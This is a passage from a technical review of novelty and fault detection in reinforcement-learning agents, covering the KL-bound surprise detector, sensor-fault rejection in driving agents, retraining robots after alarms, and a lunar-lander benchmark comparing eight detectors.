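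KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over values drawn from P, of the logarithm of each value's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is never negative, and it is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose P gives an open door a probability of 0.9 and a closed door 0.1, while Q gives each 0.5. Then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the order matters. DreamerV2 sums the divergence over the 32 variables.

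In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi define surprise as the KL divergence of an observer's beliefs after an observation from their beliefs before it. An observation that doesn't change those beliefs has zero surprise, however improbable it was. For example, if an observer has two equally plausible hypotheses and an observation has a probability of one in a million under each, its surprisal (the score OTACON used in the smart homes) is 13.8 nats. Its Bayesian surprise is zero because the hypotheses are still equally plausible afterwards.

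Itti and Baldi tested the surprise measure on eight people watching video clips. The viewers directed 72 per cent of their eye movements to places with more surprise than average, and the figure rose to 84 per cent for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at. The measure predicted their gaze better than motion, contrast or a measure of outliers did.

In their theory, the beliefs are about which model of the world is correct. A stream of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, because the observer learns to expect randomness. In DreamerV2, the beliefs are about the current latent state, and the network's weights don't change once training ends. The same stream of pixels could therefore keep producing surprise for as long as z represents them.

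### A limit that the model computes for itself

Given their objection to thresholds chosen in advance, Zollicoffer and colleagues don't compare the surprise with a fixed value. They compute a new limit at every step, by running the network again with some of its inputs missing. An empty history, h₀, replaces the real one. The observation counts as normal if

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

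Each of the three terms measures how much the full estimate differs from one made without some of its inputs. The left side, the surprise, leaves out the image. On the right, the first term leaves out both the image and the history, and the second leaves out only the history.

The right side simplifies to the average of ln [p(z|h₀,x) / p(z|h₀)] over the full estimate, and the left side is the average of ln [p(z|h,x) / p(z|h)] over the same estimate. Both sides thus measure how much the image improves an estimate, but only the left side includes the agent's memory of its history. In a familiar world, most of what the image contains can already be predicted from that history, so the image should add less on the left than on the right. When the world changes, the prediction from history is wrong, and the image has to correct it.

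This example uses invented numbers and a single latent variable that indicates whether a door is open. The agent has just used its key. The upper rows give the probability that the door is open, and the lower rows are in nats.

| | Door opens | Door stays shut | Image contradicts the full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| History alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
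| Image alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Surprise (left side) | 0.025 | 2.650 | 0.021 |
| Cost of leaving out both | 0.637 | 0.495 | 0.368 |
| Cost of leaving out the history | 0.071 | 0.017 | 1.758 |
| Limit (right side) | 0.566 | 0.478 | −1.390 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | Yes |

When the door opens as usual, the surprise is far below the limit. When the lock has broken, the surprise is a hundred times higher, but the limit barely changes. In the last column, the surprise is as low as in the normal case, yet the alarm still goes off. The limit is negative here because the image alone suggests a closed door, while the full estimate follows the history and favors an open one. The surprise is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so it exceeds any negative limit and triggers the alarm.

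The designer has no threshold to tune, because the limit comes from the same network and image as the surprise. The designer still chooses to compare these quantities and weight them equally, but makes that choice once for all environments.

The mathematical support for the limit is weaker than its practical record. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive it for an ideal case in which the surprise is exactly zero and the model's probabilities are correct. Even then, the limit holds only if the image alone makes the right states more probable than they would be with no input. For a correct model this is true on average, but a single ordinary image can be an exception. They also point out that KL divergence is not a true distance, because the direct route from one distribution to another can be longer than a detour through a third. The limit can therefore fail even when the world has not changed,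 and they present it as a useful approximation.

Randomness poses another difficulty. When the agent faces a noisy television, the past doesn't help predict the next picture, so adding the history barely changes any estimate. The two sides of the inequality are then almost equal, and small errors in the network could trigger a false detection of novelty.

The test is also meaningful only after the model has finished learning. Early in training on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the surprise exceeded the limit, so every observation counted as novel. As the network learned to use its history, the surprise fell and the limit rose.

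### Two rival detectors

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their method with RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), a detector built by Danesh and Fern. RIQN uses an ensemble of five networks with memory, each of which learns a whole distribution for the next value of each observed quantity. In the original version, each network draws eight samples of the expected observation, and the score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual observation. The samples cover randomness in the world, while differences between the networks are meant to reflect what they have not learned. CUSUM then adds up the scores over time.

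Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million normal transitions and adjusted its threshold for each environment. The final values ranged from 0.1 in the control tasks to one ten-millionth in the game Freeway, which illustrates their complaint about thresholds. Danesh and Fern had used RIQN on observations of 4 to 28 numbers, so these image-based tests were harder than the ones it was designed for.

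The other competing method, PP-Mare, uses the same DreamerV2 model as the KL bound, but it decodes the prior and the posterior into images and takes the average absolute difference between their pixels. It reports a novelty when the difference exceeds a threshold, again tuned for each environment.

### Results in games and simulated robots

The researchers trained an agent in each normal environment, then moved it to changed versions without retraining and collected 300 episodes. The changes came from existing collections for MiniGrid, Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. Zollicoffer and colleagues say they developed the KL bound and PP-Mare before choosing the Atari and Control tests, which makes it less likely that they tailored their methods to those tests.

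In normal environments, the KL bound's false positive rate never exceeded 0.01. RIQN's rate averaged 0.31 on Atari and 0.28 on the Control Suite, and reached 0.52 in the MiniGrid task. PP-Mare's rate stayed at or below 0.04.

The table shows some of the changes, with average delays in steps. For the KL bound, the AUC is for the surprise alone, not its comparison with the limit.

| Change | KL bound: delay | KL bound: AUC | PP-Mare: delay | PP-Mare: AUC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUC |
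|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement controls reversed | ≤ 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.105 | 0.962 | 2.34 | 0.890 |
| MiniGrid: lava appears around the goal | 0.110 | 0.732 | 0.170 | 0.765 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.760 |
| Boxing: the two boxers swap places | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 6.30 | 0.915 | 509.3 | 0.380 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 | 22.5 | 0.605 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.33 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.87 | 0.938 |
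| Seaquest: gravity gradually increases | 45.8 | 0.949 | 24.1 | 0.882 | 157.3 | 0.390 |
| Cartpole: much heavier pole | 49.2 | 0.774 | 43.7 | 0.522 | 5.75 | 0.890 |
| Quadruped: strong extra joint damping | 112.9 | 0.507 | 52.9 | 0.415 | 103.0 | 0.489 |
| Humanoid: heavy sensor noise | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 258.5 | 0.372 | 1.50 | 0.982 |
| Walker: light sensor noise | 17.6 | 0.573 | 50.9 | 0.407 | 2.73 | 0.883 |

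The reversed controls resemble the swapped buttons that a memory of visited states can't detect. A model that takes actions into account detected the reversed controls as soon as the agent turned. On Atari, the KL bound detected seven of the twelve changes almost immediately, and it was faster than RIQN on all twelve.

The Control Suite results are more mixed. RIQN was faster for 12 of the 24 changes, including five of the six in Cartpole. But its false positive rate was never below 5 per cent and reached 68 per cent in Cartpole, so some of its early alarms may have been luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because RIQN's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also higher than the KL bound's for light noise in all four robots.

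None of the detectors could recognise changed damping in the quadruped's joints. The KL bound's AUC was 0.512 for the smaller change and 0.507 for the larger one. Changed damping alters how a joint moves, but the effect from one image to the next may be too small to show up in the latent state. The delay of 113 steps is not evidence of detection either, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 1 per cent of steps would take about 100 steps on average to raise its first.

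Another weakness of the KL bound is its slow response to the gradual increase of gravity in Seaquest. The alarm took about 46 steps, even though an AUC of 0.949 means that surprise was usually higher after the change. The bound is applied to each step separately, without a running total like the one in CUSUM, so small increases in surprise that stay below the limit never accumulate to trigger an alarm.

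PP-Mare was sometimes quicker than the KL bound but usually had a lower AUC. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this to pixel error, which measures differences in meaning poorly. In the lava test, apparently no threshold on reconstruction error could have separated normal images from novel ones. A tiny object that changes the rules of a game can alter only a few pixels, while a harmless change of background can alter thousands.

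The KL bound also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on the Control Suite, because RIQN calculates a separate score and running total for every observed quantity.

Other world models can replace DreamerV2 with some adjustment. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried IRIS, which uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models), on three changes in Freeway. False positives remained rare, but delays averaged between 3 and 13 steps and the AUC fell to between 0.68 and 0.88. They relate this to situations that were too rare in IRIS's training. DIAMOND, a diffusion model, predicts images directly and has no latent state from which to calculate the bound, so they had to use the pixel comparison instead. It worked well, with AUCs of about 0.98, but it needs a threshold again.

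### The door seen from behind

The false positive tests ran the agent in its training environment, where it behaved as it had in training. Another MiniGrid test, FakeGoal, made the agent depart from its usual behaviour. In the normal version, the agent starts on the left, opens a door and walks to a goal on the right. It has no reason to turn round, so it never sees the door from the far side.

In FakeGoal, the researchers disabled the goal. They counted only the agent's interactions with the fake goal as truly novel, and checked whether the detectors flagged only those. Instead, the first alarm most often came when the agent looked back at the open door, which had not changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues suspect that the detectors reacted to the image because there appeared to be nothing on the other side of the doorway. The agent could have seen this view at any time during training by turning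 around.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL bound | 0.49 |
| PP-Mare | 0.46 |
| RIQN | 0.21 |
| KL bound, agent trained from both sides | 0.91 |

To test this explanation, the researchers trained another agent that started on both sides of the door. The accuracy of the KL bound rose from 0.49 to 0.91, although the formula and the change to the goal stayed the same. The detector's mistakes therefore came mainly from the agent's limited experience.

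The gap arises because the agent's experience narrows as it learns. At first, a reinforcement learner tries many actions, and its world model trains on varied data. As the policy improves, the agent keeps to the routes that earn the most reward, and the model receives hardly any examples of the rest. A policy that solves the task efficiently can thus leave the detector with a narrow standard for what is normal. A hand-written rule does not have this gap. A designer who specifies how doors work in HYDRA's model covers both sides, though the rule may be wrong.

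The back of the door counts as novel in exploration research but not in open-world research, because the world has not changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the alarm technically correct, since the agent had failed to learn about that view, but not what a user would want. A robot that stopped for an operator whenever it turned round would soon annoy its users.

Training from both sides fixed this case because the researchers already knew what was missing. They acknowledge that this is preparation for a known situation. More exploration during training would fill some gaps that researchers don't know about, but it couldn't fill them all in a large environment.

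*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) estimates how far a world model's predictions lie from its training data. It trains a VAE on the same data and uses the VAE's reconstruction error as the estimate, since the VAE reconstructs unfamiliar states badly. A planner then penalizes predictions with high error, so it avoids actions whose outcomes the world model can't reliably predict. This improved the performance of DINO-WM, a recent world model.

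Such a score might help an agent like the one in FakeGoal interpret an alarm. High surprise in a familiar situation, such as a broken lock on a door the agent has opened many times, suggests that the world has changed, while high surprise in an unfamiliar situation may only mean that the model has not learned about it. The distinction would be least useful for changes that also look unfamiliar, such as lava, because surprise and unfamiliarity would both be high.

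### Surprise as a sign of a faulty sensor

Sensor faults pose a related problem, since the image can be wrong while the prediction is right. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to decide which inputs a driving agent should ignore. The agent runs on DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2 with the same two estimates of the latent state. Training stops pulling these estimates together once the divergence between them falls below 1 nat, so a little surprise is normal. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, more intense noise produced more surprise.

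If a car has several sensors, the method first calculates the surprise for each one alone, with the others blank. It then switches sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise for those that remain. The agent acts on whichever combination gave the least surprise. With seven sensors, this takes about 14 calculations, compared with 127 to try every combination, and in the tests it did about as well as the full search. Training must include missing sensors, because otherwise a blank input would itself cause surprise.

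In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers corrupted up to five sensors but always left at least one intact. The unmodified agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the score of the agent that switched off surprising sensors fell much less. All the agents did worse when the images arrived late. A late image accurately shows the scene a moment earlier, so it is harder to recognise as faulty.

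An agent with a single camera can't switch to another sensor, so the method has the model reconstruct each image without the history and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. The agent then acts on the model's own prediction until an acceptable image arrives. This version needs a threshold, but the researchers set it from normal data.

They also trained a classifier to recognise corrupted input, using 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise, and compared it with surprise. The table gives average driving scores when 75 per cent of the images were corrupted.

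| Corruption | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Jitter in brightness or contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |
| Blocked view | 484 | 276 |

The classifier did better on the noise it had trained on and on blocked views. On the other three corruptions, it did more harm than good. Surprise never gave the best score in the table's easier rows, but its average score was positive for all five corruptions. The scores vary widely, with standard deviations from 131 to 634, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the pattern supports the argument that a detector tuned to expected faults may fail on unexpected ones.

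The researchers then applied the idea to Cosmos, a diffusion model that generates video. Cosmos has no latent surprise of this kind, so they scored each input frame by how much it differed from the frame Cosmos predicted. For a video of a robot arm pouring liquid in which 75 per cent of the input was corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised an overall quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

All of this assumes that a surprising input is faulty, but surprise alone doesn't show whether the agent should distrust its sensors or its model. If the road layout has changed, the camera that shows the change may be the most surprising sensor, and switching it off would remove the evidence. The researchers briefly tried changes of meaning in the game Crafter, such as cows that attack the player. They report some benefit from dropping the most surprising views, but this was outside the main scope of their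 work.

### Robots that retrain after an alarm

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) take the opposite approach and update the model. Their earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), traces this approach to a 2006 system by Silva and co-workers. It kept a library of small models, one for each kind of environment it had met, and created a new one when none of them could predict what was happening. Domberg and Schildbach instead retrain a single DreamerV3 model.

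Their score is simpler than the KL bound. From each state, the model predicts the next n = 15 states. Once these have occurred, the error for one measured quantity, such as speed or a joint angle, is

e = (1/n) Σ | x̂ − x |,

where x̂ is the predicted value and x the measured one. Averaging over all the quantities gives the observation residual. A second residual does the same for rewards. The agent tracks the recent mean and standard deviation of both, and starts retraining when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

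They tested it on three robots:

| Robot | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, a simulated two-legged figure | Gear ratio of a random joint halved | Most measures near normal within 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time) |
| ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot | One hind leg's motors limited to a third of their speed | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) on average |
| Real model car, one tenth scale | Moved from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes); reward back to its simulated level after about 40,000 |

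The Walker results are averages over ten runs and the ANYmal results over nine. Domberg and Schildbach also show an ANYmal run that never recovered. They say the system recognised the changes quickly, but give no detection delays or false positive rates, so it is unclear how often the robots would retrain for no reason. If a residual were Gaussian and independent from step to step, it would pass three standard deviations by chance about once in 370 steps, or every 18 seconds at the car's 20 steps per second. Real residuals are not independent, so false alarms would come in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them.

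The car's first alarm resembles the one in FakeGoal. The car's model had learned from 10 million steps in a simulator, and although the real track had not changed, it differed from the simulation in ways nobody had specified. Here, though, retraining was the right response, because the car had started to drive jerkily and crash.

Domberg and Schildbach assume that where the world model makes large errors, the policy will also have low confidence, since both learned from the same data. But in 2025 experiments, Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship, at every stage of training, between surprise and the entropy of DreamerV2's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions. A policy may well be wrong in a changed world, but it can still strongly favor one action, so monitoring its entropy would not have revealed the changes.

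After the car had adapted to the real track, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun on corners, and its reward fell by about 20 per cent. The error in the car's rate of turn had a clear peak, but the observation residual hardly rose, probably because it averages the errors in all the measured quantities. If a car has ten measured quantities with equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 20 per cent. Separate thresholds for each quantity would probably have detected the slip, but each threshold adds another chance of a false alarm.

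## Eight detectors compared on a simulated lunar lander

The tests of HYDRA, OTACON and the KL bound used different tasks, changes and scoring rules, so we can't use their results to tell which reference point works best for a given change. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench to make that comparison under one protocol. They injected nine kinds of fault into the flights of a single trained agent and ran eight detectors on the same flight records. Danesh and Fern had published an earlier set of tests with faulty sensors and changed dynamics. OOD-RL-Bench also corrects for a flaw in how such tests often score detectors.

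### The lander and its nine faults

In LunarLander, a standard reinforcement-learning task, an agent has to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. The agent observes eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step it fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none.

The policy trained for 210,000 steps and then stayed fixed. It averaged about 230 points over 30 flights, which Mittag and colleagues count as solving the task. The detectors learned what is normal from 30 clean flights of at most 500 steps. Each fault then appeared in 20 more flights, from step 166 until the end.

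| Fault | What changes | How it enters the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Edited into the record |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Edited into the record |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Edited into the record |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out | Edited into the record |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | Edited into the record |
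| Stuck actuator | An engine command often has no effect, and an earlier one repeats | Live flight |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is larger than normal | Live flight |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The same, but only when the agent fires the main engine | Live flight |
| Gradual drift | The same as dynamics scaling, but building up over 200 steps | Live flight |

Nasvytis and colleagues would call the first five sensory anomalies and the last four semantic ones. They adapted these terms from image classification, where a sensory change alters the pictures and a semantic change alters the categories. An agent's experience has no category labels, so they count a change in the dynamics as semantic instead. A stuck engine is semantic because a command no longer has its usual effect on the state. The regime switch is sensory despite its name, since the craft flies as before.

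Mittag and colleagues edited the sensory faults into the records after the flight, so the policy never acted on them. On a real craft, a false height reading could make the agent fire the wrong engine, and the resulting problems in the flight would give a detector more evidence of the fault. The test leaves out that evidence.

### Comparing flights at the same step

The end of a normal flight differs from the start, and a detector's scores differ too. Many tests, including those by Nasvytis and colleagues, compare the scores after a fault with the scores before it in the same episode. A score that always rises late in a flight therefore looks like a successful detection.

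To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took clean flights and labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty. With no real faults to detect, the AUC should have been 0.5, but it was 0.812 for Lyapunov divergence and 0.675 for PEDM, which scores the error of a one-step prediction.

They therefore paired each faulty flight with a clean one that had the same random seed, and compared scores from the same steps of both. Lyapunov divergence's average AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so most of its apparent success came from when in the flight the scores were taken. PEDM's average AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.874. When a fault affects a live flight, the two flights drift apart, so the comparison includes all the later effects of the fault. Pairing improves the experiment, but it can't improve a detector in use because the agent has no matching clean flight for comparison.

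### What each detector compares

Three of the detectors compare the current state with states from the clean flights. The Mahalanobis score, which the image tests applied to a classifier's features, is here the squared distance of the current state from the average clean state, scaled by how much clean states vary. This works best if the clean states form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. The kernel-density detector doesn't need that assumption. It places a small bump K of width h on each of the n clean states and adds the bumps up:

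p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − x_i) / h).

Here x is the current state, x_i is a clean state and d is the number of readings. The score is −log p(x). The density models that failed on images worked with thousands of pixel values, whereas d is only 8 for the lander. The third detector is an autoencoder, and its score is its error in reconstructing the current state.

Three other detectors look for patterns over time. The window-feature detector computes statistics such as the mean, spread and slope of recent readings and compares them with those of clean flights. CUSUM adds up deviations from the normal level. Lyapunov divergence finds the stretch of clean flight most like the current one and measures how quickly the two separate. If they start 0.1 apart and are 0.2 and then 0.4 apart over the next two steps, the score is the average logarithm of the growth relative to the starting distance, (ln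 2 + ln 4) / 2, or about 1.04.

PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. It trains M networks, each of which returns a Gaussian distribution over next states, and draws K samples from each. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state s′ to the nearest sample ŝ:

z = min ‖ s′ − ŝ ‖², over all M × K samples.

One close sample is enough to make a transition normal, so PEDM tolerates any randomness that its networks have learned to expect.

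Ensemble disagreement also trains several networks to predict the next state, but its score is the variance of their predictions and doesn't use the actual next state. The networks train on different random selections of the clean data, so they tend to disagree where that data is thin. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how familiar the current state and action are, even though the detector contains a dynamics model.

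An invented engine failure shows the difference. The lander is 20 metres up and falling at 2 metres per second when the agent commands the main engine to fire. A tenth of a second later, the lander should be falling at about 1.70 metres per second. If the engine doesn't fire, lunar gravity raises the speed to 2.16. Suppose that in clean flights the height averages 20 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and the falling speed averages 2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5. PEDM predicts the height correctly, and its four sampled predictions of the speed are 1.66, 1.69, 1.72 and 1.75.

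| | Engine fires | Engine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Next height | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Next falling speed | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| PEDM score | 0.0001 | 0.17 |

Both outcomes are ordinary states, and the Mahalanobis score is lower for the failure because its speed of 2.16 is closer to the average. PEDM's score is more than a thousand times higher for the failure. Ensemble disagreement would be the same in both columns because the networks receive the same state and command.

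### Results by fault

The table gives the detector with the highest AUC for each fault. The false positive rate is the share of clean scores above a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the scores after the fault. A score no better than chance would give about 0.95. The delay uses a different threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set beforehand on clean data. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

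| Fault | Best detector | AUC | False positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Window features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Window features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
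| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

These are the averages over all nine faults:

| Detector | AUC | False positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Window features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
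| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

Corrupted readings and the regime switch were easy to detect, and alarms came within a step. Window features also did better on noise and dropout than Mittag and colleagues had expected of a method for temporal patterns, probably because noise spreads out the readings within a window.

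PEDM was strongest on the three faults that changed the dynamics, but its success depended on their size. Its AUC was only 0.608 when every change of state was 15 per cent larger than normal, and 0.927 when every change was 120 per cent larger.

The result for action-conditioned dynamics may be better than it looks. Mittag and colleagues label every step after the onset as faulty, but this fault acts only when the agent fires the main engine. If that happened on a fifth of the steps, a detector that recognised every wrong transition and nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, unless the fault also had later effects it could recognise. PEDM could therefore score 0.636 even if it detects the fault well whenever the fault acts.

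PEDM's long delays come mostly from its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set it to the highest score in a separate set of clean transitions, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. After a fault, PEDM's scores were usually above those of the clean twin but below the threshold. For action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM didn't raise the alarm in any of the 20 flights.

In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set the threshold for nearly all detectors at the 95th percentile of clean scores. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps. That average covers other environments and only four of the faults, but in the original test PEDM had needed 115 steps even for the fault it caught soonest. The lower threshold also triggers an alarm on about 5 per cent of clean steps.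 Random alarms at that rate would begin after about 20 steps on average, so PEDM's short delay may be partly due to chance.

Luck also affects the fastest alarms in the original test. CUSUM responded fastest to action-conditioned dynamics, at 146 steps, but its AUC was 0.470, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The dynamics scaling results are a better argument for a fast detector. Window features took 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM, and had an AUC of 0.899.

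### Why a record of states caught the stuck engine

Kernel density detected a stuck engine better than a dynamics model did, even though it considers neither actions nor transitions. One would expect the dynamics model to be best at this, because a stuck engine changes what the agent's actions do.

The first failed burn leaves the invented lander in an ordinary state. After ten steps without the main engine, it is falling at 3.62 metres per second, and its Mahalanobis score is about 10.6, compared with an average of 2 for clean states. This suggests that a policy that keeps issuing commands to a stuck engine soon reaches states that are rare in clean flights, which a detector can recognise by comparing them with a record of past states.

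PEDM has less information than it seems, because Mittag and colleagues give the detectors the action that the policy commanded, not the one that the engine carried out. If the action the engine repeats happens to match the commanded one, the transition is normal and the prediction error is low. Errors can therefore come and go while the lander's unusual position persists, and an AUC over all later steps favours the persistent signal.

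Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this result as a diagnosis of the engine. Kernel density detects the unusual states the craft reaches after the fault, which also explains the average delay of 45 steps. It would probably miss a fault that the policy can compensate for. In CartPole, for example, the simple agent kept the pole upright even though its pushes were much stronger than it assumed, so its states may have stayed fairly ordinary while its predictions were wrong at every push.

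### Why delayed readings stay hard

If each reading arrives eight steps late, the detector sees the state from eight steps ago followed by the state from seven steps ago. This is a real transition from a clean flight, so both states and the movement between them are normal. Only the action is mismatched, because the record pairs this old transition with the command the agent has just given.

PEDM can detect this only if the agent's command has changed in the meantime. If the agent was coasting eight steps ago and is still coasting, the old transition fits the new command. The follow-up by Mittag and colleagues supports this explanation. On the lander, a detector that predicted transitions from states and actions had an AUC of about 0.68 for delayed readings, compared with 0.517 for the same detector without the actions.

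A real delay might be easier to detect than this one, in which the policy flew on fresh readings throughout. With a real delay, the policy would act on old readings and correct its course too late, which could take the lander into unfamiliar states.

### DEXTER and DEEDEE

The good results for window features fit the design of two other detectors, which also rely on statistics of recent readings. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues published in 2024, computes hundreds of statistics for each reading over the last ten steps, including peaks, correlations and frequencies, and passes them to an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data at random values until each point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points. If most values lie between 1 and 10 and one is 100, a random split between 1 and 100 separates the outlier about nine times in ten. DEXTER trains one forest for each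 reading and averages their scores.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed it for faults that are hard to see in a single step, such as a smudge on a lens that causes the same error in frame after frame. In their main tests, the readings are noisy from the start and the agent has trained with this noise. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated over time:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t.

Each error Y_t now depends on the previous one, although the overall size of the noise is meant to stay the same. DEXTER ranked these changes better than PEDM in almost every case. On more ordinary faults in Cartpole, DEXTER was better when the fault was minor, unless the fault was a constant offset to the agent's actions. When the fault was severe, PEDM's AUC was between 0.90 and 1.0 and DEXTER's was between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this gap to the ten-step window that DEXTER needs, and suggest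 combining the two methods.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the hundreds of statistics to two. One is the mean of each reading over the window. The other measures how closely the latest value resembles the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_last − x_i)².

The constants s and σ control how sensitive k is. The rest of the detector is the same as in DEXTER. The table averages the AUCs that Aljaafari and colleagues report for simulated poles and robot arms, and gives the training time for 45 episodes.

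| | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changed actions, body mass or forces | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Training time | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 seconds |

The averages in the third row hide large differences. For four of the five severe faults in Reacher, the robot arm, PEDM's AUC was at least 0.95, while DEXTER's and DEEDEE's were between 0.62 and 0.72. DEXTER's average is also slightly inflated, because two of its Reacher figures are higher here than in the original paper.

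Aljaafari and colleagues leave open how DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. A short calculation suggests that both of its statistics measure correlation indirectly. If the errors are independent with a variance of 1, they largely cancel over ten steps, and the window mean has a standard deviation of 0.32. With φ = 0.95 and the same variance, the errors mostly have the same sign, and the standard deviation rises to 0.92. Correlated errors also stay close to one another, so the expected value of d falls from 18 to about 4.

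DEEDEE needs another 100 episodes to tune σ, a drawback that Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge. If a designer chooses σ by AUC, those episodes must include examples of the faults, which again raises the objection that nobody can tune a detector on changes they don't expect.

DEXTER and DEEDEE's AUCs also come from comparisons within an episode, so natural drift could have inflated them. The problem may be small for DEXTER. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean episodes as faulty, and DEXTER could not distinguish it from the earlier part, while eight of the fifteen detectors could, including PEDM. With matched steps, DEXTER's average AUC was 0.905, close to the 0.898 of the simpler window features. Its hundreds of extra statistics therefore brought little improvement, but they made scoring a transition over a thousand times slower (about 18 milliseconds,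 compared with 0.014).

### Beyond one lander and one policy

Mittag and colleagues present their lander results as a demonstration of the benchmark, since the results come from one environment and one policy. A different policy would fly different routes and change what each detector treats as normal. The follow-up therefore trained ten policies in each of six environments, which include three simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the game Breakout.

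The best type of detector changed with the environment. Mittag and colleagues could grade the strength of dynamics scaling reliably in three of them. The strengths are not equivalent from one environment to another, so these average AUCs are best compared within a row:

| Environment | PEDM | Window features | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.602 |
| Acrobot (a swinging arm) | 0.948 | 0.621 | 0.554 |
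| Breakout | 0.727 | 0.917 | 0.784 |

A dynamics model was the best of the three at detecting changed dynamics on the lander and the arm, but the worst in Breakout. Mittag and colleagues note that they could apply the fault to the full state of the robots but only to the observations in Breakout, so "changed dynamics" may refer to two rather different faults.

Kernel density's success with the stuck engine may not carry over to more complex machines. Density estimates of this kind need far more data as the number of readings grows. On two of the walking robots, with 27 and 45 readings, kernel density's average AUC over four faults was about 0.66, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 0.92 and 0.96. These averages combine the stuck actuator with three sensor faults, so they don't show how well either detector recognised the stuck actuator alone.

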